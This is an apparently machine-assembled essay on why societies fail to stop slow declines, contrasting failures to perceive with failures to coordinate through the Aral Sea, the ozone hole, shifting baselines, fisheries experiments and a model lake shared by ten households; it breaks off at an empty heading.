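# Failure to Perceive and Failure to Coordinate in Slow Societal Decline

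## Two ways a society can fail to stop a slow decline

A slow societal decline is the gradual loss, over years or generations, of something that people depend on, such as the fish in a sea, the soil under a crop, or their say in government. Such losses usually leave time to change course, but some continue to the end. In most explanations, the people who could have stopped the decline either did not notice it, or noticed it but could not, or would not, act together to stop it. Which explanation is right matters for past cases, such as the collapse of the northern cod off Newfoundland, and for hypotheses about the future, such as gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them.

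### The puzzle and Tainter's objection

Jared Diamond's lecture *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?* (2003) grew out of an undergraduate course on collapsed societies, and he credits the students with its question. His best-known example is Easter Island, where Polynesian settlers cut down their forests for canoes, firewood and moving statues until no trees remained. The students wanted to know what the islanders said to one another as they cut down the last palm. Diamond thought the islanders must have understood the consequences.

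Critics dispute that the island's society collapsed at all. *Questioning Collapse* (2010), a post on the anthropology blog Savage Minds, describes scholars who prefer the word "resilience" because Easter Islanders are still around. Diamond finds that word absurd for a society that loses most of its population. Even among those who accept that the society collapsed, the islanders' state of mind is uncertain. The archaeologist Patrick Kirch, writing alongside de Menocal and Cook in *Perspectives on Diamond's Collapse* (2005), argued that the islanders did not understand how their environment worked. They had killed off nearly all the seabirds whose droppings fed the forest, which helped prevent it from recovering.

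Joseph Tainter, author of *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), doubted that a complex society would ever get into such a position. Tainter reasoned that once its members or administrators can see that a resource is deteriorating, we should expect them to act, since they have an administration and can move labour and materials to where the trouble is. In the passage that Diamond quotes, Tainter suggests that coping with a worsening environment "may be one of the things that complex societies do best", so it would be curious if they fell to the very conditions they were equipped to handle.

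Diamond's direct reply is short: these societies did make such mistakes, however unlikely that seemed to Tainter. As a rebuttal this is weak, because it rests on the very cases in dispute. The better reply lies in Diamond's account of how groups go wrong. Tainter's expectation holds only if the deterioration becomes apparent to somebody in a position to act, and if that somebody then wants to act and can bring the others along. Either condition can fail. Tainter's own later comment, in the forum that de Menocal and Cook opened, allows for both possibilities. Environmental damage may come long after the decision that caused it, which hides the link between benefit and cost, and entrenched interests often stand in the way of a remedy. (Tainter's preferred explanation of collapse is a different one: societies solve problems by adding complexity, complexity costs something, and the returns eventually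 diminish.)

The expectation often holds. In the lecture published on Edge, Diamond names the Inca Empire, eighteenth-century Japan, nineteenth-century Germany and the chiefdom of Tonga among the societies that recognised the danger of deforestation and managed their forests successfully. The question is therefore why only some societies respond.

### The two failures

Diamond describes four stages at which a group can go wrong: it may fail to anticipate a problem, fail to perceive it once it has arrived, fail to try to solve it, or try and not succeed. The first stage matters less for a slow decline, since people who did not foresee a loss can still notice it halfway through. Failure to perceive belongs to the second stage and failure to coordinate to the third, and Diamond gives an example of each from Montana. The state's largest private landowner is a timber company based in Seattle,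 whose executives may not know that weeds are overrunning their forest land. Montana's mining companies, however, knew they were dumping copper and arsenic waste into rivers and ponds, but until 1971 no state law made them clean up after abandoning a mine.

A **failure to perceive** occurs when a decline continues because the people who could stop it do not notice it or misread what they see. This can happen even when others know about the decline. A forester in Montana may know all about the weeds, but the failure is still one of perception if the executives in Seattle never hear about them or mistake the warning for a false alarm.

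A **failure to coordinate** occurs when people widely see a decline, but incentives or the distribution of power keep them from stopping it together. This broad definition includes the commons dilemma, where each user of a shared resource gains by taking more though all lose if all do so; elite insulation, where the harm does not reach those with the power to act, or where they profit from its cause; and short-term incentives, such as re-election or this year's profit, which reward people before the harm from the decline arrives. Game theorists use "coordination problem" more narrowly, for a situation in which people want the same outcome but each will act only if confident that the others will. The Montana miners do not fit the narrow sense, since they and the people downstream wanted different things.

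Some cases are hard to classify. Writing on Edge, Diamond describes polls that ask people in a valley below a high dam whether they fear it will burst. Concern rises closer to the dam, then drops to zero among those who live directly beneath it. Diamond treats this as denial and classes it as a failure to try, because the residents have perceived the danger and pushed it out of mind. It would be as reasonable to say that they misread a danger in plain view.

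The two failures should leave different evidence. If nobody with influence perceived a decline, documents from the time should barely mention it, and the historical record should show investments that made sense only if the resource was going to last, followed by real surprise at the end. If people perceived the decline but could not act together, the documents should be full of warnings, complaints, blocked or watered-down proposals, and arguments over who should make the first sacrifice. Neither kind of evidence is conclusive on its own, because censorship can also keep a decline out of the documents, and after almost any disaster, historians who search hard enough will find someone who predicted it. One such prediction shows little about what the people in charge believed.

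The distinction also matters in practice because the two failures have different remedies. Measurement and publicity help against a failure to perceive. Somebody has to walk the forest, count the weeds and get the count to Seattle. Counting does much less against a failure to coordinate. A better survey of the arsenic in Montana's rivers would not have made a mining company pay for its removal. That problem called for a rule, and a rule can fall short without enforcement and a change in incentives. Diamond relates that after the state passed its law in 1971, companies found they could take out the valuable ore and declare bankruptcy before the clean-up fell due, leaving taxpayers with billions of dollars in costs.

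Five questions help to tell which failure a given case involves.

1. Was there a usable signal, one that a competent observer could have told apart from ordinary ups and downs while there was still time to act? Sometimes there was none. The first farmers on the Pacific island of Mangareva had no means of detecting that the soil beneath its lush vegetation held hardly any nutrients.
2. Who held the signal? It may have been a government laboratory, or only the people who worked with the resource every day.
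3. Did they have power, either to stop the decline themselves or to make somebody else stop it?
4. Did they know that others saw it too? Ten people who each privately suspect a decline are in a different position from ten who have discussed it.
5. What would acting alone have cost them? A person who would lose a livelihood by holding back, while everyone else carried on, has a reason for inaction that no further evidence about the decline will remove.

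If the answer to the first question is no, the society failed to perceive the decline, and hardly anyone is to blame. If there was a signal but the powerful never received it or sincerely disbelieved it, the failure is still one of perception, though a less innocent one. Once people with power accept that the decline is real, the last two questions become relevant.

### Chosen decline: the Aral Sea

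A society may also choose a decline, meaning that its decision-makers foresee a loss and accept it for the sake of something else. From a distance, this can look like a failure to perceive or to coordinate. Calling a decline chosen requires evidence from before the event that the loss was forecast and that a decision-maker weighed it against some gain and went ahead. Leaders' later claims that they had always known what would be lost are weak evidence.

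The Aral Sea in Central Asia comes close to meeting that test. It was once the world's fourth-largest lake, but Soviet irrigation projects diverted water from the two rivers that fed it, the Amu Darya and the Syr Darya, chiefly to grow cotton. Micklin's *Desiccation of the Aral Sea* (*Science*, 1988) reports that between 1960 and 1987 the lake's level fell by nearly 13 metres, and it lost 40 per cent of its area and 66 per cent of its volume.

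The attitude behind the projects was older than the decline. Siegelbaum's essay, also titled *Desiccation of the Aral Sea*, quotes a 1939 speech by Usman Iusupov, first secretary of the Uzbek Communist Party. Iusupov objected that the Amu Darya emptied its water "without benefit into the Aral Sea" while farmland in Samarkand and Bukhara went short. According to Micklin, who summarises the Soviet literature without quoting it, planners in the 1950s and 1960s predicted that more irrigation would shrink the sea substantially. A number of experts thought this worthwhile because a cubic metre of river water earned far more on a field than in the sea. They regarded the Aral's eventual reduction to a remnant of brine as both desirable and inevitable.

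Later accounts agree. *Disaster by Design* (2012) mentions a cost–benefit analysis that valued the fishery at a fraction of the cotton. *Sea changes* (Wheeler, 2016), an ethnography of the fishing towns, also describes the Soviet authorities as well aware that the sea would dry up, though it presents this as the familiar version of a story that the rest of the work complicates. Wheeler cites Micklin, so the two sources are not fully independent. Still, the evidence on the shrinking of the water itself is good. Better gauges would not have saved the sea, since the planners already had the forecast. A pact to share the river water more efficiently would not have saved it either, so long as the plan was to put as much of that water as possible on the fields.

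However, the planners had not chosen everything that followed. Most of the experts expected few side effects. Some believed that the sea had little influence on the climate beyond its immediate shore, and that a hard crust of sodium chloride would form over the dry bed and hold the more harmful salts in place. No such crust formed, and by Micklin's account the wind was carrying about 43 million tonnes of salt a year off the exposed bed. Satellite images confirmed 29 large storms between 1975 and 1981. A few scientists had warned of serious harm, but the planners did not heed them. Resources' *The Disappearing Aral Sea* also distinguishes the damage to the sea, which planners recognised in advance, from the consequences they failed to anticipate. The planners' error about the salt and the climate is therefore better described as a failure to perceive, despite the warnings.

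Evidence of damage did not change the policy either. *Asia's Environments* (2021) notes that the losses were plain by the mid-1960s, yet planners kept adding cotton acreage well into the 1980s. 17 Moments in Soviet History's *The Aral in Crisis* records that the fields continued to receive their designated volumes of water through years of drought. EBSCO's *Supreme Soviet Declares the Aral Sea a Disaster Area* describes a 1970s forecast that assumed irrigation would become more efficient and put the sea's level in 1990 at 46.3 metres. The improvements never came, and the actual level that year was 38 metres. It is unclear whether anyone in authority redid the original calculation with the salt storms included. If nobody did, it is hard to describe the losses of the later years as chosen.

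Soviet planners chose to shrink the Aral Sea, but the people of its fishing towns had no part in that choice. The sea's commercial catch fell from 48,000 tonnes in 1957 to nothing by the early 1980s. National Geographic's *A Soviet sea, killed by an obsession with 'white gold'* quotes a local who remembered that everyone knew about the problem but that it had been almost impossible to publicise. For the towns, this was a failure to coordinate of the elite-insulation kind, because people noticed the decline but those who could have reversed it were benefiting from the cotton. In the forum that de Menocal and Cook opened, the human ecologist Alf Hornborg objected to Diamond that talk of what a "society" decides underrates power structures and conflicts of interest that no amount of good management will reconcile. The objection is sound, and it means that any description of a decline as "chosen"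 should identify who chose it.

### Lack of means, and attempts that fail

Two other outcomes can look like these failures, and both belong to Diamond's fourth stage. In the first, a society lacks the means to solve the problem. Montana loses hundreds of millions of dollars a year in its fight against introduced weeds, and everyone concerned knows about them. But the roots of one species, leafy spurge, go down 20 feet, and the chemicals that kill such weeds can cost $800 a gallon, as Diamond reports on Edge. In the second, a solution exists but costs too much. Carleton College's *Why do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?* (2005), a course outline of the matching chapter in Diamond's book *Collapse*, lists this case separately. A remedy may be far too expensive for any single household or firm but easily affordable for all of them together, and then the obstacle is coordination.

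The other outcome is a sincere attempt that does not work, often because it starts late. Diamond's example in 2003 was the illegal release of 32 foxes in Tasmania, which previously had none. Environmentalists raised the alarm in about March 2002 and begged the government to act before the breeding season in July. The government debated the matter and committed a million dollars in about June. Diamond did not yet know the result. If such an effort fails, people still saw the problem and tried to solve it, although the three months of debate may need a separate explanation.

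### Predictable surprises and the warning-response gap

A related idea is the "predictable surprise", described by Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins. Bazerman's *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* (2006) defines it as an event that catches an organisation off guard even though its leaders had all the information they needed to anticipate it. The attacks of 11 September 2001 are a leading example. Nobody in the US government knew of the plan to use four airliners, but officials knew that hijackers had tried to use a French airliner as a missile in 1994 and that screening at American airports was lax.

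The definition answers the first three diagnostic questions, since it requires that there was a signal, that leaders had it, and that they had the power to act. It does not explain why they did nothing, which Bazerman attributes to a mixture of cognitive, organisational and political causes. People are too optimistic and give the future too little weight, and officials have friends in the industries that a remedy would hurt. A predictable surprise can therefore be a failure to perceive, a failure to coordinate, or some of each. Bazerman would not consider this a defect, because he thinks it is a mistake to look for a single cause. In Harvard Gazette's *Missed opportunities* (2014), he asks "did I not notice or did I notice and not act?" and answers that the truth is often somewhere in the middle. This is a fair warning against treating the two failures as exclusive, but it is less useful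 to someone deciding whether to spend money on monitoring or on enforcement.

Researchers on conflict prevention have a similar concept, the warning-response gap, in which forecasters warn of a coming war or massacre and governments do not act in time. George and Holl (1997) gave an early account of it in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*. When Woocher (2008) wrote *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Early Warning*, forecasts had improved a good deal, but scholars still lamented that decision-makers made little use of them. Woocher identifies two usual remedies, more accurate models and better channels for getting warnings to policymakers, both of which address a failure to perceive. But Woocher also concludes from the psychological literature that policymakers tend to risk a larger loss later rather than accept a certain one now, and a more precise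 forecast will not necessarily change that.

Researchers have since disagreed about whether the main fault lies in the response or in the warnings. Monnier, Benett and colleagues, in *Warning Without Response*, blame misaligned incentives and a low tolerance for risk more than weak evidence. They add that in some places the capacity to respond quickly does not exist, which is again a lack of means. Meyer and Otto (2016), in *How to warn*, think that the literature has overemphasized political will and taken the warnings themselves for granted, even though a scattered sign of trouble is not yet a warning. Meyer, De Franco and Otto treat the whole problem as one of persuasion and ask why officials accept some warnings but ignore, disbelieve or shelve others. Disbelief points to a failure to perceive, whereas shelving a warning that officials believe usually points to a failure to coordinate.

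### A lake with ten households

Both failures are easier to follow in a small example, such as a lake with ten households on its shore that all live by fishing. Each household has one boat and its own nets, and decides for itself how long to stay out and how much to bring home. The fish breed in the lake and replace what the households take, as long as enough remain. Catches vary with the weather and the season. Every household knows what it caught this week and roughly what it caught last year, but nobody has ever counted the fish in the lake. The families meet at the landing place and at weddings. No one owns the lake, no outside authority limits the catch, and the next water worth fishing is too far away to reach by boat.

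## Why a slow decline can go unperceived

### A trend lost in noise

Suppose that the fish in the lake begin to decline by 3 per cent a year, and the ten households hire a biologist to survey the stock every summer. Fish are hard to count in murky water, so suppose also that each survey has a typical error of 30 per cent. A true stock of 1,000 tonnes will often be measured as 700 or 1,300. The real change from one summer to the next is then about a fourteenth of the typical error in comparing two surveys. In 47 years out of 100, the survey will show more fish than the year before.

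The biologist can do better by fitting a line through all the surveys so far. On a logarithmic scale a steady percentage decline is a straight line, here with a slope of −0.03 a year. After n yearly surveys, the standard error of the fitted slope (roughly, how far it tends to stray from the true one) is

$$SE = \frac{0.3}{\sqrt{n(n^2-1)/12}}$$

where the quantity under the root measures how widely the survey years spread around their midpoint. By a common convention, a trend counts as real once it is at least twice its standard error. After five surveys the standard error is 0.095, three times the trend itself. After ten it is 0.033, still larger than the trend. Only at the 17th survey does it drop to just under half the trend, and by then 38 per cent of the fish are gone.

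The 17th survey is a slightly optimistic estimate, because the fitted slope varies by chance and the biologist has only about an even chance of having crossed the threshold by then. The chance reaches four in five only at the 22nd survey, when the households have lost 47 per cent of the fish. Cutting the survey error to a third only halves the wait, roughly, because the standard error falls much faster with extra years than with extra precision.

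| Error in each survey | Rule for accepting the trend | Surveys needed | Fish gone by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Trend equals its standard error | 11 | 26% |
| 30% | Trend is twice its standard error | 17 | 38% |
| 30% | Same, with four chances in five of passing | 22 | 47% |
| 10% | Trend is twice its standard error | 9 | 21% |

The households might save the biologist's fee by pooling their own records. If ten logbooks each had an independent error of 30 per cent, their average would have an error of about 9.5 per cent. The actual error would be larger, because a cold summer spoils the fishing for every boat. A household with a better net can also bring home as much as ever from a lake with fewer fish, so its catch may not show that the stock has fallen. The people counting northern cod had the same problem.

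The threshold is also a choice. A household willing to act as soon as the trend equals its standard error could do so at the 11th survey, with 26 per cent of the fish gone. But if the stock were steady, the same rule would raise a false alarm about one time in six. For a decade or more, the noise makes a correct warning hard to distinguish from a mistaken one, and the length of the delay depends partly on who bears the burden of proof.

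### The baseline moves

A steady decline eventually shows through the noise if somebody keeps the first survey and compares later ones with it. The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly argued that his own profession did not do this. In his one-page 1995 essay, *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries*, he wrote that each generation of fisheries scientists takes as normal the stocks it found at the start of its career. The next generation begins with smaller stocks and measures change from there. Pauly called the result "a gradual accommodation of the creeping disappearance of resource species". He proposed treating old anecdotes as data, such as a complaint by a colleague's grandfather that bluefin tuna kept getting tangled in his mackerel nets in the Kattegat in the 1920s.

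In *The Catches of Global Marine Fisheries*, a lecture to New Zealand fishing interests, Pauly (2016) showed photographs that Loren McClenachan had gathered of trophy fish landed at Key West, Florida, in 1956, the 1980s and 2007. The anglers look equally pleased in each, although McClenachan estimated that the average trophy shrank from about 20 kilograms to a little over 2. However, the anglers' smiles are poor evidence of what they believed about the history of the reef.

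In *Evidence for Shifting Baseline Syndrome in Conservation* (2009), Sarah Papworth and colleagues set out what a proper test of the syndrome requires. Independent data must show that the environment has changed, and people's perceptions must be consistent with those data. If older or more experienced people then describe a different past from younger ones, the cause may be *generational amnesia*, in which the old have not passed on what they know. If people who lived through the change believe that things were always as they are now, that is *personal amnesia*. Papworth and colleagues tested residents of a Yorkshire village, whose beliefs about local birds they could check against survey records, and found signs of both.

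Most of the later research meets only part of this standard. Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 studies from 30 countries that compared how people of different ages or levels of experience judged environmental change. Of the 77 measures of perception in these studies, 64 showed a clear direction. In 55 of those, older people held the higher baseline or reported more change. The pattern was strongest for depleted resources, mostly fish (22 of 23), and weaker for climate (24 of 31).

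This result is consistent, but the studies behind it are weak. Soga and Gaston counted only the direction of each effect, not its size, because the studies differed too much to combine. Every study surveyed people at a single moment, so none tracked how a population's baseline changed, and most had no detailed record of past conditions to compare with people's memories. Older people may sometimes remember the past as better than it was, but the reviewers think this cannot explain much, since almost all the places studied really were deteriorating. About four-fifths of the measures came from fishers, farmers and others in primary industries. There is much less evidence on officials, and the review cites a contrary study of people who manage bird populations in Britain, which found that their experience made no significant difference to the bird numbers they thought normal or worth aiming for.

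When researchers have compared public perceptions with records, they have sometimes found them fairly accurate. *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* (Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2025) examines a new district of Harbin, in north-eastern China, where the environment had worsened and then improved. Official counts of fish species in the river fell from 79 in the 1970s to 34 in 2000, then recovered to 64 by 2020. In an online survey of 1,018 people, most correctly judged the direction of change in green space, water quality and fish species. How long people had known the place predicted their knowledge of it, but their age did not. People who got their information from state-run television knew less about the area's earlier condition.

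Gao and colleagues had to treat the official figures as the truth. Their respondents also tended to say that everything had improved, so in a recovering district they could be right without remembering past conditions accurately. Those who had been there before the recovery began and still reported only improvement had apparently forgotten the decline. The finding about experience still matters, because a town whose population turns over quickly could lose its baseline within a few years, without any generational change.

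Baselines can also move within a person's recent memory. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how often people in the continental United States mentioned the weather on Twitter. They used a word list to find weather posts among 2.18 billion posts that 12.8 million users sent between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week of the year, they used the average temperature of 1981–1990 as a fixed reference. They then tested whether the same departure from that reference drew less comment in places that had experienced it repeatedly in recent years.

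In the coldest quarter of the data, people stopped remarking on cold spells after about five years of similar cold. They seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced between two and eight years earlier, with the most recent of those years counting most. To test whether people had simply adapted and commented less because the cold no longer bothered them, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still worsened mood after five to ten years of exposure. When the researchers applied the moving baseline to climate simulations of a high-emissions century, the United States warmed a great deal, yet on average 26 per cent of years were cooler than people would have expected.

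The same arithmetic applies to the lake. If the households compared each year's fishing with the average from two to eight years earlier, and their catches tracked the stock, a decline of 3 per cent a year would always look like a shortfall of about 14 per cent. The shortfall would look no worse after forty years, when 70 per cent of the fish had gone, than after ten.

Twitter posts are an uncertain measure of what people perceive. Someone who no longer posts about the heat may still say, if asked, that summers have become hotter. The results for hot weather were less precise than those for cold and held clearly only in humid conditions. They also concern ordinary temperatures, and Moore and colleagues expected people to find it harder to get used to storms, droughts and fires. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* gives some support for this expectation.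 In the survey it analysed, people who had lived through more record-breaking days were more likely to rate the heat of 2022 as worse than in earlier years, though their belief in climate change did not measurably differ.

If people notice sharp breaks but not gradual drift, presenting a gradual change as a series of breaks might help them see it. Liu, Snell and colleagues tested this in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025). They told American participants about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake where people skated. Some participants saw a graph of average winter temperature over 80 years, while others saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers paired the graphs so that both showed equally strong trends. Among the 766 people whose answers they kept, those who saw the freezing record rated the town's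 harm from climate change at 7.5 out of 10 on average, against 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. The freezing-record group also estimated a larger change in temperature, though they had seen no temperatures. In a repeat with records from five real lakes, the average ratings were 7.8 and 6.7.

In a further experiment with 392 people, 73 per cent of those who saw the freezing record thought they saw a sudden shift, compared with 56 per cent of those who saw temperatures, though neither record contained one. Liu and colleagues showed that an ideal statistical model used to look for sudden shifts is prone to the same error. In a temperature series, the model can account for a slow drift as ordinary scatter around an average. A yes-or-no series has no separate scatter to account for the drift, so the model detects a jump in the chance of freezing.

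The gain is real but modest. People who saw the temperature graph already gave the town 6.6 out of 10, so they had largely noticed the trend. They also saw all 80 years at once, while people with a moving baseline lose track of the earlier years. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people usually experience climate change one year at a time, and that nobody knows whether the effect lasts or leads to action. The ten households would gain more from painting the first year's count on the boathouse wall.

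### Misreading how the system works

People with good numbers and a fixed baseline may still misread what they see because they misunderstand how the numbers fit together. Suppose a different version of the lake holds 1,000 tonnes of fish when nobody fishes it. A stock of S tonnes adds 0.2 × S × (1 − S/1,000) tonnes a year. A full lake adds nothing because it has no room for more fish, and a half-full lake adds 50 tonnes, the maximum. The households take 80 tonnes every year and are skilled enough to find the fish even when few remain.

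The households land 80 tonnes of fish a year for 23 years, but in the 24th only about 41 tonnes are left to catch. All that time they were catching more than the lake could replace and using up the stock that had built up before they came. They could not have known this from their steady landings. Someone who measured the stock would have seen it fall, but might have been reassured by the early years, when the annual fall shrank from 80 tonnes to about 30 because the smaller stock grew faster. Once the stock drops below half its original size, growth weakens again and the decline speeds up.

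Following this requires a good understanding of the difference between a *stock*, the amount present, and the *flows* that add to it and take from it. In *Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?* (2009), Matthew Cronin, Cleotilde Gonzalez and John Sterman found that many well-educated adults lack this understanding. They showed people a graph of how many customers entered and left a department store each minute. Nearly everyone could find the minute when the most people entered. Fewer than half could tell when the most people were in the store, which is when the line for people leaving rises above the line for people entering. Many instead picked the moment of greatest inflow, as if a stock must rise and fall with its flows. Simpler displays, familiar settings and incentives did not eliminate the error.

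Erling Moxnes's *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* (1998) comes closer than a puzzle about a shop to showing that such mistakes matter to people experienced in their field. Economists usually explain overfishing by the commons dilemma, and Moxnes tested whether it would occur without any rivalry between boats. He recruited 83 people, most of them from the Norwegian fisheries sector, and asked each to manage the same simulated stock, which nobody had fished before. Each played alone with exclusive rights to the fish, so a player who caught less at first would get the whole benefit later.

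They still overinvested. On average, their fleets ended up 60 per cent too large, and they reduced the stock to 15 per cent below its best level. As in many real fisheries, they had too many boats and then needed tight limits on the catch.

The lake example suggests how this can happen. An unfished stock gives large catches at first, which seem to show that another boat would be profitable. By the time catches per boat fall, the owner has already bought the boats, which last for decades. Moxnes later described the habit behind such decisions as a "wait and see" rule, in which people carry on until trouble appears and then correct. Moxnes (2023) argues that people trust this rule because it takes little effort and works for many everyday problems, but that it leads to overinvestment when a renewable resource responds slowly.

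The experiment is valuable because it rules out the main alternative explanation, a failure to coordinate, by giving the fishery one owner and no rivals. However, it was an exploratory study of a single simulated fishery. Perhaps more important, a stock 15 per cent below its best level is far from collapse. Misreading the dynamics was enough to waste a good deal of money and some fish, but explaining the destruction of a fishery requires something else that keeps the oversized fleet at sea after the trouble has appeared.

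Explaining the dynamics to people may not help much either. In a later experiment, Moxnes (2009, *Are advice adhered to?*) gave players two competing pieces of advice, one reflecting the common misunderstanding and the other close to the best policy. The good advice had only a modest effect. It worked better when worded as strong allegations from an activist than as a systems analyst's explanation of stocks and flows.

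### Those who see are far from those who decide

In the cases so far, people missed a decline they were observing themselves. In larger societies, decision-makers usually rely on other people's observations, and a sound observation can be lost or altered before it reaches them. For example, the United Nations compiles world fisheries statistics from national reports, and for years these showed the global catch still growing. Pauly and Reg Watson calculated in 2001 that the catch had been falling since the late 1980s, and that over-reporting from China had hidden the fall from anyone who relied on the world total. In their account, Chinese officials won promotion by raising output, which gave them a reason to report increases.

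The Antarctic ozone hole is a better test because the delay and the response are both easy to date. Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that would otherwise harm living things. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy this ozone. Models predicted a slow global loss of a few per cent, and nobody expected a large hole over Antarctica in spring.

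The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone from the ground at Halley Bay since the 1950s. In the early 1980s, Jonathan Shanklin was working through a backlog of its records. He recalled in *Reflections on the Ozone Hole* (2010) that he had plotted some figures for an open day to reassure the public that nothing had changed. The spring values looked low. His senior colleague Joseph Farman was cautious because the ageing instrument might be faulty, but a replacement gave low readings too. Farman, Shanklin and Brian Gardiner published the finding in *Nature* in May 1985. Average October ozone had dropped from roughly 300 Dobson units, the standard measure of the ozone overhead, to about 200.

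Shigeru Chubachi had already recorded unusually low ozone at Japan's Syowa station in 1982. He presented his measurements at a conference in Greece in 1984, where they attracted little notice. He had only about a year of data, which made it hard to tell one unusual spring from noise, whereas the Halley record went back almost three decades.

An American satellite had been measuring ozone over the whole region since 1978. Pawan Bhartia and Richard McPeters, who worked on the data, write in *The Discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018) that NASA's software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units as suspect but did not delete them. In the popular version of the story, the computers discarded the low readings as errors, and the hole stayed hidden until the British paper made NASA look again. According to Bhartia and McPeters, the team noticed in 1984 that a growing number of the flags for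 October 1983 were over Antarctica. The ground station at the South Pole had reported about 300 units, so the team suspected its own instrument, but the ground readings later turned out to be wrong. The team had already submitted a summary of its findings for a conference when the British paper appeared.

Bhartia and McPeters have an interest in disputing the popular version, which makes their team look foolish, but the conference summary supports them. Their account is also more instructive. An automatic filter that deletes correct data is easy to fix, but here competent people saw the signal, made a sensible check, and got a false answer from a source they had good reason to trust. The delay was about a year, and the British took about as long to satisfy themselves.

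States acted quickly after the British paper. In March 1985, shortly before it was published, about twenty states had signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but did not require cuts. In September 1987, 28 months after the paper, 24 states and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties agreed to end that use entirely.

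The agreement on CFCs probably depended on more than perceiving the loss. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, maintained in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the ozone hole did not drive the talks, because nobody had yet established its cause. Aircraft measurements firmly tied it to chlorine from CFCs only around the time of the signing. Talks on CFCs had also begun before anybody published the discovery of the hole, and the United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. The hole probably did more to raise public concern, and to prompt the later move from a halving to a full ban, than to bring about the first agreement. It still seems fair to call the years before 1985 a failure to perceive this particular loss. The treaty came quickly partly because of circumstances that other declines lack, such as a small number of CFC producers and the prospect of substitutes.

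### The objection that someone always notices

A society can fail to perceive a decline even when some people notice it. Chubachi noticed the low ozone, and a few Soviet scientists warned about the salt from the Aral Sea. In the studies that Soga and Gaston collected, older fishers generally remember bigger catches, which is how researchers know that younger ones have a lower baseline. If a failure to perceive required that nobody had noticed, there would be hardly any examples, and the idea would explain very little.

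The definition covers only the people who could have stopped the decline. That answers the objection, but it makes the concept easy to abuse. Whenever powerful people do nothing, a sympathetic historian can say that they had not perceived the problem. Sometimes they will have had reasons not to perceive it, or somebody will have paid to keep them in doubt. So the claim needs evidence about what they believed at the time, preferably from decisions in which a mistake would have harmed them. Moxnes's players clearly meet this standard. They had no rival to fear and nothing to gain from an oversized fleet, so the natural explanation for why they built one is that they misunderstood the fishery.

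The reliability of a warning also matters. If a ministry monitored sixty stable lakes with surveys as rough as the one above, about ten would appear at any given time to be declining by more than one standard error, and their biologists might write to warn the ministry. If one more lake really were declining, its biologist's letter would look much like the others.

The remaining causal claim is that people with the power to act would have acted if they had believed in the decline. It is weakest where they came to accept the evidence but carried on as before.

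## Why a decline that everyone sees may go unaddressed

### The extra net

Suppose the ten households by the lake all trust the biologist's count and know what one more net would do. An extra net brings its owner fish worth 10 a season. It also thins the stock, which lowers the value of every household's catch by 2, including the owner's. The owner still comes out 8 ahead, although the ten households together lose 20 from the thinner stock and gain only 10 from the net.

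| Other households that set an extra net | This household's result if it sets one | Its result if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | +8 | 0 |
| Four | 0 | −8 |
| All nine | −10 | −18 |

In every row, the household is 8 better off if it sets the net. But if all ten do so, each ends up 10 worse off than if none had. This is a **commons dilemma**, and more information cannot solve it, because the table already assumes that everyone knows the figures. Promises also do little, since a household gains 8 by breaking its promise whether or not the others keep theirs. A fine of more than 8 would work if someone can collect it. If offenders have a one in four chance of getting caught, the fine has to exceed 32.

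The economist H. Scott Gordon used this reasoning in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954) to explain why fishermen on rich grounds often stay poor. As long as fishing pays better than other work, more boats arrive, until the extra profit is gone. A fisherman who leaves a fish in the sea cannot be sure it will be there tomorrow. The biologist Garrett Hardin made the argument famous with *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), in which herdsmen keep adding cattle to a shared pasture. The same problem arises wherever rivals each gain by going ahead, including among companies competing to build AI.

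Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) added that large groups usually fail to pursue an interest their members share, unless somebody compels the members or rewards them individually. The lake example shows one reason why size matters. An extra net earns its owner 10 but does 20 of damage, which all the households share equally. With ten households, the owner's share of the damage is only 2. With two, it is 10, which cancels the gain, and a sole owner would bear all 20 and so would not add the net.

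### When everyone wants the same outcome

A **coordination problem** in the strict sense has a different structure. Suppose that the marsh where the fish spawn is silting up. The ten households could clear it in a day, but only if all of them helped. Each would give up 5 and then gain 12. If one household stayed at home, the others would give up their 5 and gain nothing.

If the other nine households go, the tenth has no reason to stay at home, because going brings it a net gain of 7 and staying brings nothing. If anyone is missing, going brings a net loss of 5, so a household that expects an absence should stay at home too. Going is worthwhile only if the chance that all nine others will come is at least 5/12, or about 42 per cent. Suppose each household thinks every other household is 90 per cent likely to come, independently of the rest. The chance that all nine will come is then 0.9⁹,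 or about 39 per cent, so all ten stay at home and the marsh silts up, even though they all want to prevent it and think each of the others is likely to come.

A meeting may be all they need, because if all ten say they will come, nobody who believes the others has a reason to break the agreement. A meeting would do little about the nets unless the people there also set up a penalty.

Repetition can make the first problem resemble the second. Suppose the households agree that if anyone sets an extra net, all of them will do so from the next season on. A household that cheats then gains 8 once and loses 10 in every later season. If it values each season at least half as much as the one before, it does better by complying, as long as the others comply and cheating is detected. Both conditions are hard to meet, and much of the research on real commons is about how people meet them.

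### Users who govern a commons themselves

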